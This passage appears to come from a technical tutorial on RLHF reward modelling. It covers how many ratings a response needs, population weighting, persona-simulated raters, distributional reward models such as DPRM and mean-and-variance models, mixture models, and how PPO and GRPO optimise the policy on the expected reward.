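The main obstacle to estimating an individual's rewards is having too few labels from that person. An annotator who picks the more concise answer 95% of the time has a 36% chance of picking it in all of 20 comparisons, in which case the Bradley-Terry fit gives no finite reward gap. Developers can avoid this by pulling each person's estimate towards the average of similar people, but this assumes that the person is like the others, which the labels were collected to determine.

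### How many ratings a response needs

Ratings are the only option on this list that recovers the mean without assuming a choice model. Their main statistical drawback is sampling error. The standard error of a mean rating from n randomly chosen people is the standard deviation of the ratings divided by √n. Responses A and B in the Distributional Preference Reward Model example both have a mean rating of 0.6, but their standard deviations are 1.2 and 0.2. A's is larger because a tenth of people give it −3 instead of 1.

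| Raters | Standard error, A | Standard error, B | Chance that no rater objects to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 35% |
| 30 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.003% |

Ten raters are plenty for B but far too few for A. The standard error makes a small sample of A look better than it is, because the errors are lopsided. With ten raters, there is a 35% chance that all of them give A a 1, making it appear both excellent and uncontroversial. It would take about 550 raters to show with 95% confidence that A's mean of 0.6 is higher than that of a response everybody scores at 0.5.

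Real datasets are usually at the end of this table with the fewest judgements per item. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) uses a hate speech dataset with an average of about four annotators per text and a toxic comment dataset with about six. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) uses ten judgements per scenario, collected from a pool of 550 people.

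A reward model doesn't need an accurate mean for every response it trains on. A developer with 10,000 ratings can buy 100 for each of 100 responses or one for each of 10,000. Least-squares regression converges to the mean in either case, because the model can average over similar responses, and covering more responses probably helps it predict ratings for new prompts. But one rating per response isn't enough to check whether a predicted distribution is right. It therefore makes sense to collect few ratings on each of many training responses, and to have a hundred or more raters judge each response in a small test set.

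### Choosing and weighting the population

The standard error measures how well a sample represents the people it came from, who may not be the people the developer cares about. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim to represent human preferences is hard to assess until the population is specified. A chatbot's paying customers, the adults of a country and the people affected by the chatbot's answers have different mean rewards. If 10% of the customers but 20% of the country's adults object to response A, its expected reward is 0.6 among the customers and 0.2 among the adults.

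Once the developer has chosen, reweighting can correct a lopsided sample. Each group's mean rating counts in proportion to the group's share of the population, whatever its share of the sample. This also lets developers oversample a minority on purpose. Suppose that they recruit 50 people from a group that makes up 10% of the population and 50 from everyone else. They get five times as many minority ratings as a random sample of 100 would contain on average. For a response on which the groups don't differ, however, the weighted mean is only as precise as one from 61 random raters:

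$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{50\times 0.018^2 + 50\times 0.002^2} \approx 61$$

Here 0.018 and 0.002 are the weights of one majority rater and one minority rater. If the groups do differ, the exchange can be very good. For example, when the minority is exactly the people who object to response A, the weighted mean is always 0.6.

Reweighting only helps if the developer has recorded the traits that predict people's ratings, and it cannot recover the opinion of a group with nobody in the sample. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* found that raters' overall tendency to favour one kind of action was similar across all the demographic groups it recorded, so weighting by those groups would hardly have changed the average tendency. Wu and Bodhwani point out that people with similar backgrounds can still disagree, and that splitting a sample by age, gender and religion at once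 soon leaves very few people in each subgroup.

### Datasets that record who gave each judgement

Many preference datasets don't allow any of this. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, from which Li and colleagues took their prompts, contain no demographic or subgroup labels, according to *MixDPO* (2026). *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that after 2022 the developers of major models almost stopped disclosing who their annotators were. It also reports that HelpSteer2, which at first published only the mean scores of five annotators, has since added their individual ratings.

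*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links each rating from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers to a pseudonymous ID and a detailed profile of the rater. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later project that uses the data for personalised training, reports that the participants came from 75 countries and that the original team recruited them all through Prolific, an online research platform. The team also matched samples of 300 people each in the United Kingdom and the United States to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Participants described their values and the behaviour they wanted from an AI system, then held conversations that averaged 3.4 turns and rated the responses.

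Those two national samples are the best basis in PRISM for a population mean, since the remaining participants come from many countries and were not matched in this way. If three hundred people had all rated response A, their ratings would be enough to estimate its mean to within about 0.14 at 95% confidence. But PRISM's participants held their own conversations, so a low score may come from a critical person or from a bad response.

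Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta, is much larger, with 15,000 participants from five countries recruited through the polling company YouGov, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). The dataset's own paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), reports that 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English and that at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 of its prompts. It describes Community Alignment as the first preference dataset in which several annotators judge the same prompts.

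However people are sampled, they can only choose from the responses they are shown. A language model's responses to a prompt are often so similar that people with different preferences have nothing to disagree about. The researchers therefore also generated the candidates for each prompt to differ from one another, and found that this made diverse preferences easier to learn.

However, Community Alignment's labels are choices. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) treats each label as a choice from four responses, which gives three pairwise comparisons. These labels can support linked comparisons or separate rewards for groups of annotators, but they can't be averaged directly as ratings. Neither dataset has what response A requires, which is a hundred or more ratings of the same response from one well-defined population.

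### Simulated raters

Li and colleagues considered a real crowd too expensive, so they had their commercial language model produce a distribution over the six categories for each response in 12,000 pairs from Anthropic's data.

The model first estimated a prior distribution, using a prompt that described it as representing "a wide range of people's thoughts" and instructed it to divide 100% among the categories. For the rejected response in each pair, the prompt also included the distribution for the chosen one and a statement that people thought the rejected response was worse. The original annotator's verdict therefore influenced the simulated opinion of the crowd. If that annotator held a minority view, the simulation was likely to attribute it to the majority.

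The same model then played seven personas, each of whom picked one category:

- a strict expert scientist, aged 60
- an amiable kindergarten teacher, aged 25
- an aggressive politician, aged 40
- an impulsive teenager, aged 18
- a responsible CEO, aged 50
- an eccentric artist, aged 35
- a helpful assistant

Each verdict updated the distribution as if one more person had joined the group. If μ_i is the current share for category i, N is the number of people counted so far, and v_i is 1 for the persona's chosen category and 0 for the others, the new share is

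$$\mu_i' = \frac{N\mu_i + v_i}{N+1}$$

The seven personas supply 41% of the final distribution if the prior counts as ten people, and 88% if it counts as one. Finally, when a distribution put all its probability in one category, Li and colleagues moved a small amount, such as 0.1%, to the next most likely category.

The update averages votes correctly, but the voters are an odd group. Scientists and CEOs each get a seventh of the personas' votes, the "helpful assistant" isn't a kind of person, and no persona is just an ordinary user. Wu and Bodhwani, who surveyed 70 works on pluralistic alignment, note more generally that inventing many distinct personas doesn't show how common each one is in a population. Adding personas also reduces error more slowly than adding people, because the same model generates all their judgements and they are likely to share its errors. If the personas' errors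 have a correlation of 0.5, the average of seven personas has 76% of the error of one, and adding more can't bring it below 71%. The average of seven independent raters would have 38%.

Recent evidence gives some reason to expect such shared errors. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models' content moderation labels with those of human annotators from different groups. On three of the datasets, the models' labels were least like those of annotators who were 18–30, male and from Sub-Saharan Africa, and most like those of annotators who were 30–50, female and from Oceania. On a fourth dataset, the closest groups varied by model. The models were not given personas, so the study measures the bias that a persona prompt would have to overcome, but not whether the prompt would succeed.

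Wu and Bodhwani require a persona to bring the model's answers closer to those of real members of the group, not merely to change them. The persona should also leave answers unchanged on questions where the groups agree, because a model that invents differences there is reproducing a stereotype. They also warn that the percentages a model reports and the answers it gives when sampled are different measurements. The Distributional Preference Reward Model uses the first for its prior and the second for its personas. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated distributions are biased and propose collecting real preferences in future work. Until someone compares the simulated distributions with real preferences, their mean is an untested estimate from one model.

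### Exaggerated ratings

Real raters who care about the result have a reason to exaggerate when their ratings are averaged, because a more extreme rating moves the mean further. Suppose that ten people rate two responses, P and Q, on the Distributional Preference Reward Model's scale. Six would honestly give P a 1 and Q a 0.5, and the other four would give the reverse.

| | Mean of P | Mean of Q |
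|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| The four rate P at −3 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| The six also rate Q at −3 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The four win if only they exaggerate. Once the six do the same, P leads again, but only because more people support it. Everybody now uses only the two ends of the scale, so the ratings are effectively votes again and no longer show how strongly people prefer a response, which was the reason for collecting ratings. The policy would also learn that two good responses are harmful.

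The lopsided scale makes the problem worse. Someone whose honest rating is 0.5 can raise it by 0.5 or lower it by 3.5, so a false complaint can move the average seven times as far as false praise. A symmetrical scale would remove this imbalance but not the incentive to exaggerate. Rescaling each person's ratings to the same range would limit what exaggeration can gain, but it would also erase real differences in how much people care. Using the median would make most exaggeration pointless, since moving a rating further from the median doesn't change the median, but the policy would no longer be maximising the expected reward.

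Raters' incentive to distort their ratings depends on who they are. A paid contractor who will never use the chatbot has little to gain from distorting a rating, and may not know that the developer will average it. Customers who rate answers on topics they care about have more reason to exaggerate, and an organised group has more still. Giving people randomly chosen responses to rate makes it harder for such a group to concentrate on the answers it wants to change.

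## Training a reward model that predicts how judgements are distributed

A standard reward model gives each response a single score, which estimates how good the response is but not how much people agree about it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied this problem on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each pair of responses. The annotators' preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs, most often over the length of the answers. A Bradley-Terry model trained on the majority labels gave its favoured response an average 79% chance of winning when the annotators agreed, and 80% when they disagreed.

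A reward model can instead predict the whole distribution of judgements, and the policy is then trained on the mean of that distribution. That mean is the expected reward only if the training data and the loss determine it, and in several published designs they don't.

### Six categories and a transport cost

Li and colleagues built the Distributional Preference Reward Model (DPRM) on OPT-1.3B, a small open language model. DPRM's last layer outputs the six predicted shares, and training compares them with the simulated crowd's distribution for the same response.

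Li and colleagues smooth unanimous distributions so that the model doesn't learn to be completely certain. Ordinary label smoothing spreads a little probability over all the other categories. If everyone found a response helpful and harmless, moving one percentage point into each of the other five categories would lower its mean reward from 1 to 0.89 and teach the model that some people found it harmful. DPRM's targeted smoothing would move all five points to the next most likely category. If that were "neutral and harmless", the mean would fall only to 0.975.

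The proof that targeted smoothing does less damage assumes that the next most likely category is the one with the nearest score. If everybody finds a response unhelpful but harmless, the category with the nearest score is "helpful and harmful", because both score −1. Smoothing by this rule would then add the false report of harm that it was meant to prevent, though at 0.1% the error would be tiny.

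The loss is the least cost of moving probability from the predicted distribution μ to the observed one, ν. Moving one unit of probability between two categories costs the difference between their scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OT}}(\mu,\nu) = \min_{T \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,|s_i - s_j|, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \mu_i, \quad \sum_i T_{ij} = \nu_j$$

T_ij is the amount of probability that moves from category i to category j. Li and colleagues illustrate the loss with a response that 90% of people find helpful and harmless and 10% find neutral and harmless, so the target is [0.9, 0.1, 0, 0, 0, 0]. Two models get the 90% right but misplace the other 10%. One puts it in the third category, "unhelpful and harmless", and the other in the sixth, "unhelpful and harmful":

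$$0.1 \times |0.5-(-1)| = 0.15 \qquad\qquad 0.1 \times |0.5-(-3)| = 0.35$$

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is −Σ ν_i log μ_i. It depends only on how much probability the model gives to the categories that people chose, so it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. (Strictly, both losses are infinite, since both models give no probability to a category that a tenth of people chose. If each model left 0.1% there, both losses would be 0.79.)

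### What the transport loss measures

The transport loss limits the error in the mean reward. Any plan T that turns the predicted distribution into the observed one also accounts for the difference between their means, so

$$\big|\bar r_\mu - \bar r_\nu\big| = \Big|\sum_{i,j} T_{ij}(s_i - s_j)\Big| \le \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,|s_i - s_j|$$

The right-hand side equals the loss under the optimal transport plan, so a model with a small transport loss must have nearly the right expected reward. In the example, the target's mean is 0.95 and the two predictions have means of 0.80 and 0.60, so their errors in expected reward are 0.15 and 0.35.

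However, the loss can be large even when the predicted mean is correct. For example, if response A gets a 1 from 90% of people and a −3 from 10%, and response B gets a 1 from 20% and a 0.5 from 80%, both have a mean of 0.6. Predicting B's distribution for A gives the correct mean but a loss of 0.70. The loss therefore trains the model to predict disagreement as well as the average.

This loss can't teach the model to distinguish "unhelpful, harmless" from "helpful, harmful", because both score −1 and moving probability between them doesn't change the loss. A model could predict that everyone finds an unhelpful, harmless answer harmful and still have zero loss. This wouldn't affect the policy's reward, but it would make the predicted shares an unreliable estimate of how many people think a response is harmful.

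Li and colleagues also prove that a response with a higher expected reward is closer, in transport distance, to one that everyone calls helpful and harmless. This theorem restates the definition of the reward, because the distance to unanimous approval is 1 − r̄. It doesn't support their interpretation that the policy learns to give responses that more of the population favours, since a response that more people prefer can still have a lower expected reward, as in the Pell Grant case.

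### One rating per response

The transport loss has a more serious problem when each response has only one rating. Suppose that a random person chooses category k with probability p_k. The observed distribution then has everything in category k, and the only possible plan moves all the predicted probability there. Averaged over people, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_k\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OT}}\big] = \sum_i \mu_i D_i, \qquad D_i = \sum_k p_k\,|s_i - s_k|$$

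D_i is the average distance between score s_i and the score that a random person gives. The loss is an average of these distances, with weights μ_i that the model outputs. The loss is lowest when all the weight is on the median score, which has the smallest D_i. The model therefore learns to predict that everyone gives the median score.

For response A, predicting the true distribution gives an average loss of 0.72, while predicting that everyone rates it 1 gives a loss of 0.40. The model would learn the second prediction and give A a reward of 1 instead of 0.6, while giving B a reward of 0.5. It would therefore score A half a point above B, although their expected rewards are equal and A badly misleads a tenth of its readers.

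Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem. Its average over people is −Σ p_k log μ_k, which is lowest when μ equals p, even if each response has only one rating. But it ignores how far apart the categories are, so it may need more data to estimate the mean accurately.

More ratings per response help the transport loss, but only once there are enough of them. With six raters, there is a 53% chance that none of them objects to A, so predicting that nobody objects still gives the lowest expected loss. With seven, the chance falls to 48%, and the best prediction becomes one objector in seven, which gives a mean of 0.43. Many real datasets have fewer than seven ratings per response, so a reward model could miss the objections of a tenth of the population without any sign of this in the training loss.

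DPRM mostly avoids this problem because its simulated crowd supplies a full distribution for each response. But Li and colleagues have in mind a service provider that gathers feedback from its users, where most responses would probably have at most one rating. A developer in that position could use cross-entropy, or a loss that squares the gaps between the predicted and observed cumulative shares at each point on the scale. The observed shares average out to the true share, so the squared loss recovers the distribution from single ratings and still accounts for the distance between scores.

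Zhang and colleagues trained a similar model on human ratings from HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. They fitted a five-way classifier by minimizing the KL divergence, which differs from cross-entropy only by a constant. They then used its predicted probabilities of scores of 1 and 5 to identify pairs of responses on which people strongly disagreed. Given one such pair and one on which people agreed, the classifier ranked the disputed pair as more divisive 65% of the time. Single-number reward models did so 48–49% of the time, no better than guessing. A model can therefore learn something about disagreement from a few ratings per response, but this one would still miss many disputed answers.

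### Distributions learned from comparisons

Most preference data are comparisons, so Siththaranjan and colleagues developed *distributional preference learning*, which infers a distribution of rewards for each response from comparisons alone. Their experiment with numbers between 0 and 1 shows how this is possible. The number 0.9 is worth 1.8 in half the comparisons and nothing in the other half, so it wins half the time against both 0.1 and 0.7. No single score for 0.9 can produce this result, because 0.7 always beats 0.1 and must have a higher score. A wide distribution can produce it, and the models learned wide distributions for the numbers above 0.8.

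The *mean-and-variance* model gives each response a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It treats a comparison as one random draw from each response's distribution, and the higher draw wins:

$$P(y \succ y') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(y')}{\sqrt{\sigma(y)^2+\sigma(y')^2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the response the annotator chose. If the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, the response with the higher mean has a 76% chance of being chosen, compared with 59% if both standard deviations are 3. Siththaranjan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with two outputs instead of the usual one, and passed the second through a function that keeps the standard deviation, σ, positive.

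The *categorical* model has ten outputs, which are the probabilities of ten evenly spaced reward levels u_1 to u_10 between 0 and 1. The response with the higher level wins, and ties count as half:

$$P(y \succ y') = \sum_{i>j} \hat p(u_i \mid y)\,\hat p(u_j \mid y') + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \hat p(u_i \mid y)\,\hat p(u_i \mid y')$$

Neither model's mean is a reliable estimate of the expected reward. Because a normal distribution is symmetrical, the mean-and-variance model always predicts a win rate above 50% for the response with the higher mean. Responses that mention the Pell Grant win 20% of their comparisons with responses that don't, so a model that fits this win rate must give them a lower mean, however much the mention is worth to low-income students. At best, a high variance would show the developer that some preference was being outvoted.

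In the categorical model, the likelihood depends only on the order of the ten levels, while the mean also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose that a joke is at level 6 for 90% of people and at level 1 for the rest, and that a plain answer is at level 5 for everyone. If the levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the joke has a mean of 0.50 and the plain answer 0.44. If level 1 stood for −1 instead of 0, the joke's mean would be 0.40, below the plain answer's, but every predicted win rate would be the same. The designers chose the even spacing, and comparisons cannot test that choice.

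Both models also draw the two rewards independently, although the same annotator, with the same tastes, judges both responses.

### A measure of hidden disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues present the distributions mainly as a way to detect disagreement. Besides the variance for each response, they compute a figure for a whole dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_y[\hat\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}_y[\hat\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}_y[\hat\sigma(y)^2]}$$

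Here y ranges over the prompt-response pairs in the dataset. An r² of 1 means the text alone explains all the variation in reward, and 1 − r² is the share that comes from hidden context, such as who the annotator was.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on Anthropic's preference data, in which annotators judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both doesn't receive the standard as an input. In the original data, however, the prompts indicated which standard applied, because those in the harmlessness half were mostly attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the human annotator, it agreed with the human's label 63% of the time.

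| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected the conflict that the experimenters had planted, but the r² values themselves are much less informative. For the same helpfulness data, one model attributes 11% of the variation to hidden context and the other 37%. Part of the difference probably comes from an extra term in the categorical model's loss that rewards spread-out distributions. Comparisons also don't fix a zero point for each prompt, so differences in zero point between prompts can raise r² without changing any prediction. Comparing r² between two datasets under the same model therefore gives reasonable evidence, but an r² of 0.89 doesn't mean that people agree about 89% of what makes an answer helpful.

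Results differ on whether the extra output reduces accuracy. In the original experiments, mean-and-variance and Bradley-Terry models were equally accurate on helpfulness, at about 68%. Zhang and colleagues later found that a model trained with the original mean-and-variance loss predicted annotators' choices 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 66% and 68% for a Bradley-Terry model.

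Zhang and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by using more of the information in annotators' judgements. Their version treats a difference in reward of less than 0.5 as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one. It also assumes that the rewards for two responses are correlated if many annotators call the responses tied. It matched the Bradley-Terry model's accuracy on both datasets and ranked disputed pairs as more divisive 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2.

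### Identifying the mean and the variance

Win rates don't determine the scale of a mean-and-variance model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. For example, means of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a win rate of 92%, and so do means of 4 and 0 with standard deviations of 2.

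A common factor for the whole dataset wouldn't do much harm, because a developer could adjust the KL coefficient β to compensate. But annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, so the factor can differ between prompts. The tuned policy would then move much further from the reference policy on some prompts than on others, for no good reason. Two responses to a prompt also have two means and two variances but only one win rate, so the reward model can estimate all four values only by generalising from other prompts.

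Fang and colleagues add two *anchors*, which are fixed thresholds τ_1 < τ_2 on the reward scale. Annotators say whether each response is above or below each threshold. If q_1 and q_2 are the shares of people who place it above τ_1 and τ_2, and z_k = Φ⁻¹(q_k), then the standard deviation s and the mean r have only one solution:

$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

For example, if the thresholds are 0 and 1, a response that 84% of people place above 0 and 50% place above 1 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If 98% place it above 0 and 50% above 1, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 0.5.

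Training minimises the ordinary comparison loss plus λ times the anchor loss. For each pair, the comparison loss uses the share of annotators who preferred each response instead of the majority's choice. The anchor loss is a cross-entropy over three classes: below both thresholds, between them and above both. Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true means and variances as both datasets grow, and that the smaller dataset limits the speed of convergence.

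The anchor labels are ratings on a three-point scale, so this remedy for comparisons requires collecting ratings as well. (The graded preferences that Zhang and colleagues used also fix the scale, because their thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 are in units of reward.) The method still assumes a normal distribution. With thresholds at −2 and 0, 90% of people place response A above both and 10% place it below both. Then z_1 equals z_2, and the formula for s divides by zero. Real training would return a large number instead, but that number wouldn't describe two opposed camps.

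In the experiments, the anchor labels came from another reward model or a DeepSeek-V4 judge, not from people. A single judge scored each response, and the score determined the response's class. A spread learned from such labels partly reflects how hard the judge is to predict rather than how much a population disagrees.

The judge's labels improved accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, accuracy rose from 72% with Bradley-Terry to 80% with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek judge. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The models without anchors had no access to the judge, so some of the gain may come from the extra preference information in DeepSeek's labels rather than from a better estimate of variance. Training a Bradley-Terry model with the same extra labels would help separate these effects.

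### Rewards for user types and for individuals

Developers can also model the people who disagree, instead of describing their disagreement by a distribution. If they know each annotator's type, they can average separate reward models for each type, as Shirali and colleagues recommend, using the population shares p_k as weights.

If the types are unknown, a *mixture model* can estimate them along with the rewards. It assigns the following probability to all the labels from one annotator:

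$$P(\text{labels}) = \sum_k p_k \prod_j \sigma(\Delta_{k,j})$$

Δ_k,j is type k's reward for the response the annotator chose in comparison j, minus its reward for the rejected one. Training usually alternates between two steps. The first uses the current rewards to estimate how likely each annotator is to belong to each type. The second refits each type's reward to everyone's labels, giving more weight to annotators who are more likely to belong to that type.

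Identifying the types requires several labels from each annotator, as the population that divides over jokes shows. Nine in ten people slightly prefer the joke and choose it 62% of the time, while the other tenth find it offensive and almost never choose it. An annotator who picks the plain response once has a 23% chance of belonging to the offended type. After five plain choices in a row, the chance is 94%. If each annotator gives only one label, the product has a single factor and the sum is the pooled win rate, which isn't enough to identify the types.

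A developer who knows the types may still not know how strongly their members feel. In this population, the joke's expected reward is below the plain response's only if the offended type's gap is larger than 4.5. At exactly 4.5, its members would choose the joke about 1.1% of the time. The developer would need roughly 270 choices from them, all for the plain response, to conclude with 95% confidence that the gap is larger. The developer must also choose the number of types, and with too few, the model merges a small group into a larger one.

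Other methods give each person a position on a continuous scale instead of a type. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, describe one from Poddar and co-workers, called variational preference learning. An encoder reads a fixed number of one person's comparisons and summarises them as a hidden variable z. The reward model takes z as an extra input:

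$$P(y \succ y' \mid x, z) = \sigma\big(r(x,y,z) - r(x,y',z)\big)$$

To estimate the expected reward, a developer could compute z for each member of a representative sample and average r(x,y,z) over them. The method requires a record of which labels came from the same person. It is also prone to *posterior collapse*, in which the reward model learns to ignore z and gives everyone the same reward. Kalra and colleagues observed this in simulated control tasks and report that earlier work found it in language models. Collapse is easy to overlook when estimating the expected reward because the average would look normal, even though it would be the pooled Bradley-Terry reward, which ranks responses by Borda count. Developers can check for collapse by testing whether people who gave opposite labels get different rewards.

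Kalra and colleagues do not use annotators' identities. They turn each option into a vector, subtract the rejected option's vector from the chosen one's, and find the main directions in which these differences vary. They model a new user's reward as a weighted combination of those directions and estimate the weights from a few of that user's comparisons. They tested the method on simulated driving and robot control, following earlier work by Luo and co-workers on language models.

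The anonymous comparisons provide the directions but not the number of people who favour each, which is needed for an average. Personalisation doesn't need this information, because the new user's answers determine the weights. Computing an expected reward would require a representative sample of people to answer the same kind of questions. The formula also gives every user positive weights that add up to 1, which largely removes differences in how strongly people feel. The main directions may not reflect disagreement between people. If responses differ mostly in length and everyone prefers short ones, length will still be a main direction.

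### Margins from estimated disagreement

A cheaper method keeps the single-number reward model and changes how hard training pushes two responses apart. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked Llama-3 70B to judge each training pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers. If n_y of the n judgements favour response y, the pair gets a margin between 0 and 1:

$$m = \frac{|n_y - n/2|}{n/2}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

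A pair with unanimous judgements has a margin of 1, an 8–2 split gives 0.6 and an even split gives 0. The larger the margin, the more the preferred response's reward must exceed the other's to achieve the same loss.

The test set had 150 pairs. Three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response, and the average of their estimates was used as the population's preference. On 106 prompts with more than one good answer, the margin raised the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates from 0.57 to 0.63. On 44 prompts with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The standard error of a correlation from 106 pairs is about 0.06, so the gain is only suggestive. Ten samples from one language model also measure how much that model's judgements vary, which may not match how much people disagree.

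With plenty of human labels, the margin would make predictions worse. If 80% of people prefer one response, the ordinary loss is lowest at a reward gap of 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% win rate. With a margin of 0.6, it is lowest at 1.81, or an 86% win rate. The method is therefore best suited to data with one label per pair, where the synthetic judgements add information that the labels lack. Padmakumar and colleagues recommend it for developers who can't afford to collect their preference data again. Its target is still the share of people who prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it.

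### Choosing a design

A developer who has ratings and wants only the expected reward can use least-squares regression, which predicts the mean directly. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on HelpSteer2, regression predicted annotators' preferences slightly better than the five-way classifier, at 67.5% against 65.9%. Predicting the distribution is useful for finding disputed responses and for changing the scores later. If the developer decides that the worst category should score −4 instead of −3, they can recompute the weighted sum from the predicted shares, whereas they would have to retrain a regression model.

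| Design | Data needed | Output | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on ratings | One or more ratings per response | Mean reward | Hides disagreement |
| Category shares, transport loss (DPRM) | Many ratings per response | Share in each category | With few ratings, predicts only the median opinion |
| Category shares, cross-entropy | One or more ratings per response | Share in each category | Treats near and distant mistakes alike |
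| Mean and variance | Anonymous comparisons | Normal distribution | Higher mean always goes to the predicted majority's choice |
| Ten reward levels | Anonymous comparisons | Probability of each level | Mean depends on arbitrary spacing |
| Mean and variance with anchors | Comparisons and three-point ratings | Normal distribution on a fixed scale | Can't represent opposed camps |
| One reward model per known type | Comparisons labelled by type | One reward per type | Too few labels for small types |
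| Mixture or hidden user variable | Several linked comparisons per person | One reward per type or person | Merges types or ignores differences between people |
| Margin from estimated disagreement | Comparisons and synthetic judgements | One reward | Overstates majorities |

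## Optimising the policy on the expected reward

Whichever reward model a developer chooses, the policy update receives one number for each response. When that number is the expected reward, the best policy has a simple formula that shows how disagreements between people are resolved. Some common training shortcuts change how much weight each person gets, which leads to a different policy without any warning.

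### The training loop

One round of training has five steps:

1. Sample a prompt x from the training set and a response y from the current policy.
2. Use the reward model to predict how the population would judge y.
3. Take the mean of that distribution, r̄(x,y).
4. Subtract the KL penalty, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).
5. Adjust the policy's parameters so that responses with higher totals become more likely.

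Only the second and third steps differ from standard RLHF. Suppose DPRM predicts that 70% of people will find a response helpful and harmless, 20% neutral and harmless, and 10% unhelpful and harmless. The expected reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.7. If the response is 4.5 times as probable as it was under the reference policy and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 4.5 ≈ 0.15, which leaves a reward of about 0.55.

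Li and colleagues tuned three policies in this way, with 2.7, 6.7 and 7 billion parameters. They ran PPO for one epoch at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, with responses of up to 512 tokens, on one machine with three 32-gigabyte GPUs. For the largest policy, a Llama 2 model, the reward rose during training and then levelled off. They don't report β, which is a serious omission because different values of β can produce very different policies from the same expected rewards.

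The fifth step uses a *policy gradient*. Write R(x,y) for the total after the penalty and b(x) for a baseline, which is the total that the policy usually gets on this prompt. The gradient of the objective J is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Big]$$

The difference R − b is the *advantage*. Training makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) explain in their survey *LLM Post-Training* that the baseline reduces noise. It doesn't change the average gradient, because the probabilities of a policy's responses always add up to 1, so they can't all rise at once.

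PPO estimates the baseline with a second network, the *critic*, which trains alongside the policy. If the critic predicted a total of 0.4 in the example, the advantage is 0.15. PPO also clips each update. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set fraction, commonly 20%, raising it further on the same batch of responses does not increase the objective.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 reasoning model, needs no critic. It samples a group of G responses to the same prompt and compares each one with the rest:

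$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four responses have expected rewards of 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and −0.2, their mean is 0.4 and their standard deviation is about 0.35. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of 0.85, 0.28, 0.57 and −1.70. It clips updates as PPO does, but usually adds the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

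### Why the policy learns only from the mean

For a population of user types with shares p_k, the reward part of the objective on one prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_u\big[r(x,y;u)\big] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\sum_k p_k\, r_k(x,y) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\bar r(x,y)$$

This expression is linear in the rewards because it multiplies each by a probability and adds up the results. The sum over people can therefore come first, and only its result, r̄, affects the policy. The KL term contains no rewards. PPO receives only one number computed from DPRM's six predicted shares, so a regression model that predicted the same means would train the same policy.

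Predicting the distribution can still help in two ways. First, it may give a better estimate of the mean, for example because the reward model learns more from a full set of opinions than from their average, although plain regression did slightly better in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Second, the policy's goal can use another summary of the distribution instead of the mean, such as its lowest tenth or the share of people who find a response harmful.

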